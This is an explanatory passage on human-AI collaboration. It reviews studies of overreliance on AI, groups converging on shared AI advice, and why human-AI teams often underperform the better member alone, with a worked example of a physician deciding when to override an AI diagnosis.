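People can check an AI system too little or in the wrong places. Akgun and Toker describe a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers, who reported on 936 tasks they had done with AI. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability, or in their ability to evaluate the AI's work, reported more. This is a problem for the theory of transactive memory, in which trust in a colleague's expertise is a sign that the system is working, because the same trust in an AI system may be a sign that nobody is checking its work.

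Akgun and Toker surveyed 891 students in the United States and Türkiye. Students' confidence in working with AI did not directly predict whether they thought critically about its output. Their practical experience with AI predicted this only indirectly, through how they divided the work with the AI and whether they reworked what it produced. The result is plausible but far from conclusive, because students rated their own critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question, and those who divide up work carefully may simply be careful people.

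Meske and colleagues' interviewees saw little need to check their human colleagues, especially senior ones. One said that if a supervisor states something, it must be right. People may therefore catch an AI system's mistake but miss the same mistake from their manager. A comparison of AI and human advice should count the errors in both, including those people don't look for.

AI can also make team members more alike. Meske and colleagues cite research by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced their unique knowledge. Small groups benefited, while larger groups could do worse. People who rely on the same source can share its errors, like two pilots who read their speeds from the same wrong card. If four members of a tumour board consult the same AI system before they meet, their agreement may just reflect the system's opinion. They could avoid this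 by writing down their own views before consulting it.

### People with AI against AI alone

People working with an AI system often do worse than the system alone, although a team could in principle do at least as well by always accepting the system's answer. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations fell short of that standard on tasks that involved making a decision and did better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to exceed it when people alone were better than AI alone, and to fall short when AI was better. Most of these experiments came before today's language models.

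A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an AI system is right 80 percent of the time, a physician is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 48 percent of cases, only the AI in 32 percent, only the physician in 12 percent, and neither in 8 percent. A physician who always knew which answer to choose would be right in 92 percent of cases. One who tossed a coin whenever the two disagreed would be right in 70 percent, better than working alone but worse than always accepting the AI's answer.

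If the physician never gives up a correct answer, they must accept more than 62.5 percent of the AI's correct answers in the cases where they disagree to beat the AI alone. If the AI improves to 95 percent accuracy, the requirement rises to 92 percent. As the system improves, a person has less room to override it without making the result worse. Physicians can still add a great deal when they have information that the system lacks, because they will be right more often when it is wrong.

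Meske and colleagues summarize three conditions that Fügener and colleagues name for a useful combination of people and AI: they must have different strengths, recognize those strengths, and divide the work accordingly. Recognizing the strengths is often the difficult part. Student consultants and board members face the same problem with human colleagues, but in a team with AI, a wrong judgement about who knows best can make the team perform worse than one of its members.

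The Procter & Gamble experiment can't show whether people add anything to AI, because it had no group in which AI worked alone. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the sentences the AI wrote for them, while others kept none. Those who kept most of the AI's sentences may have guided it with careful questions and thrown out its worst ideas, or they may have added almost nothing. Scoring a few hundred proposals GPT-4 wrote without help would have shown which was true.

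The Microsoft study has the opposite gap, since it had no group of physicians who could consult the system. In the next stage, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, researchers plan to compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones. That will show whether the system's advantage holds outside a simulation. To find out whether the physicians and the system do better together, the hospital would also need a group of physicians who record their own diagnosis, see the system's, and then decide whether to revise their own.
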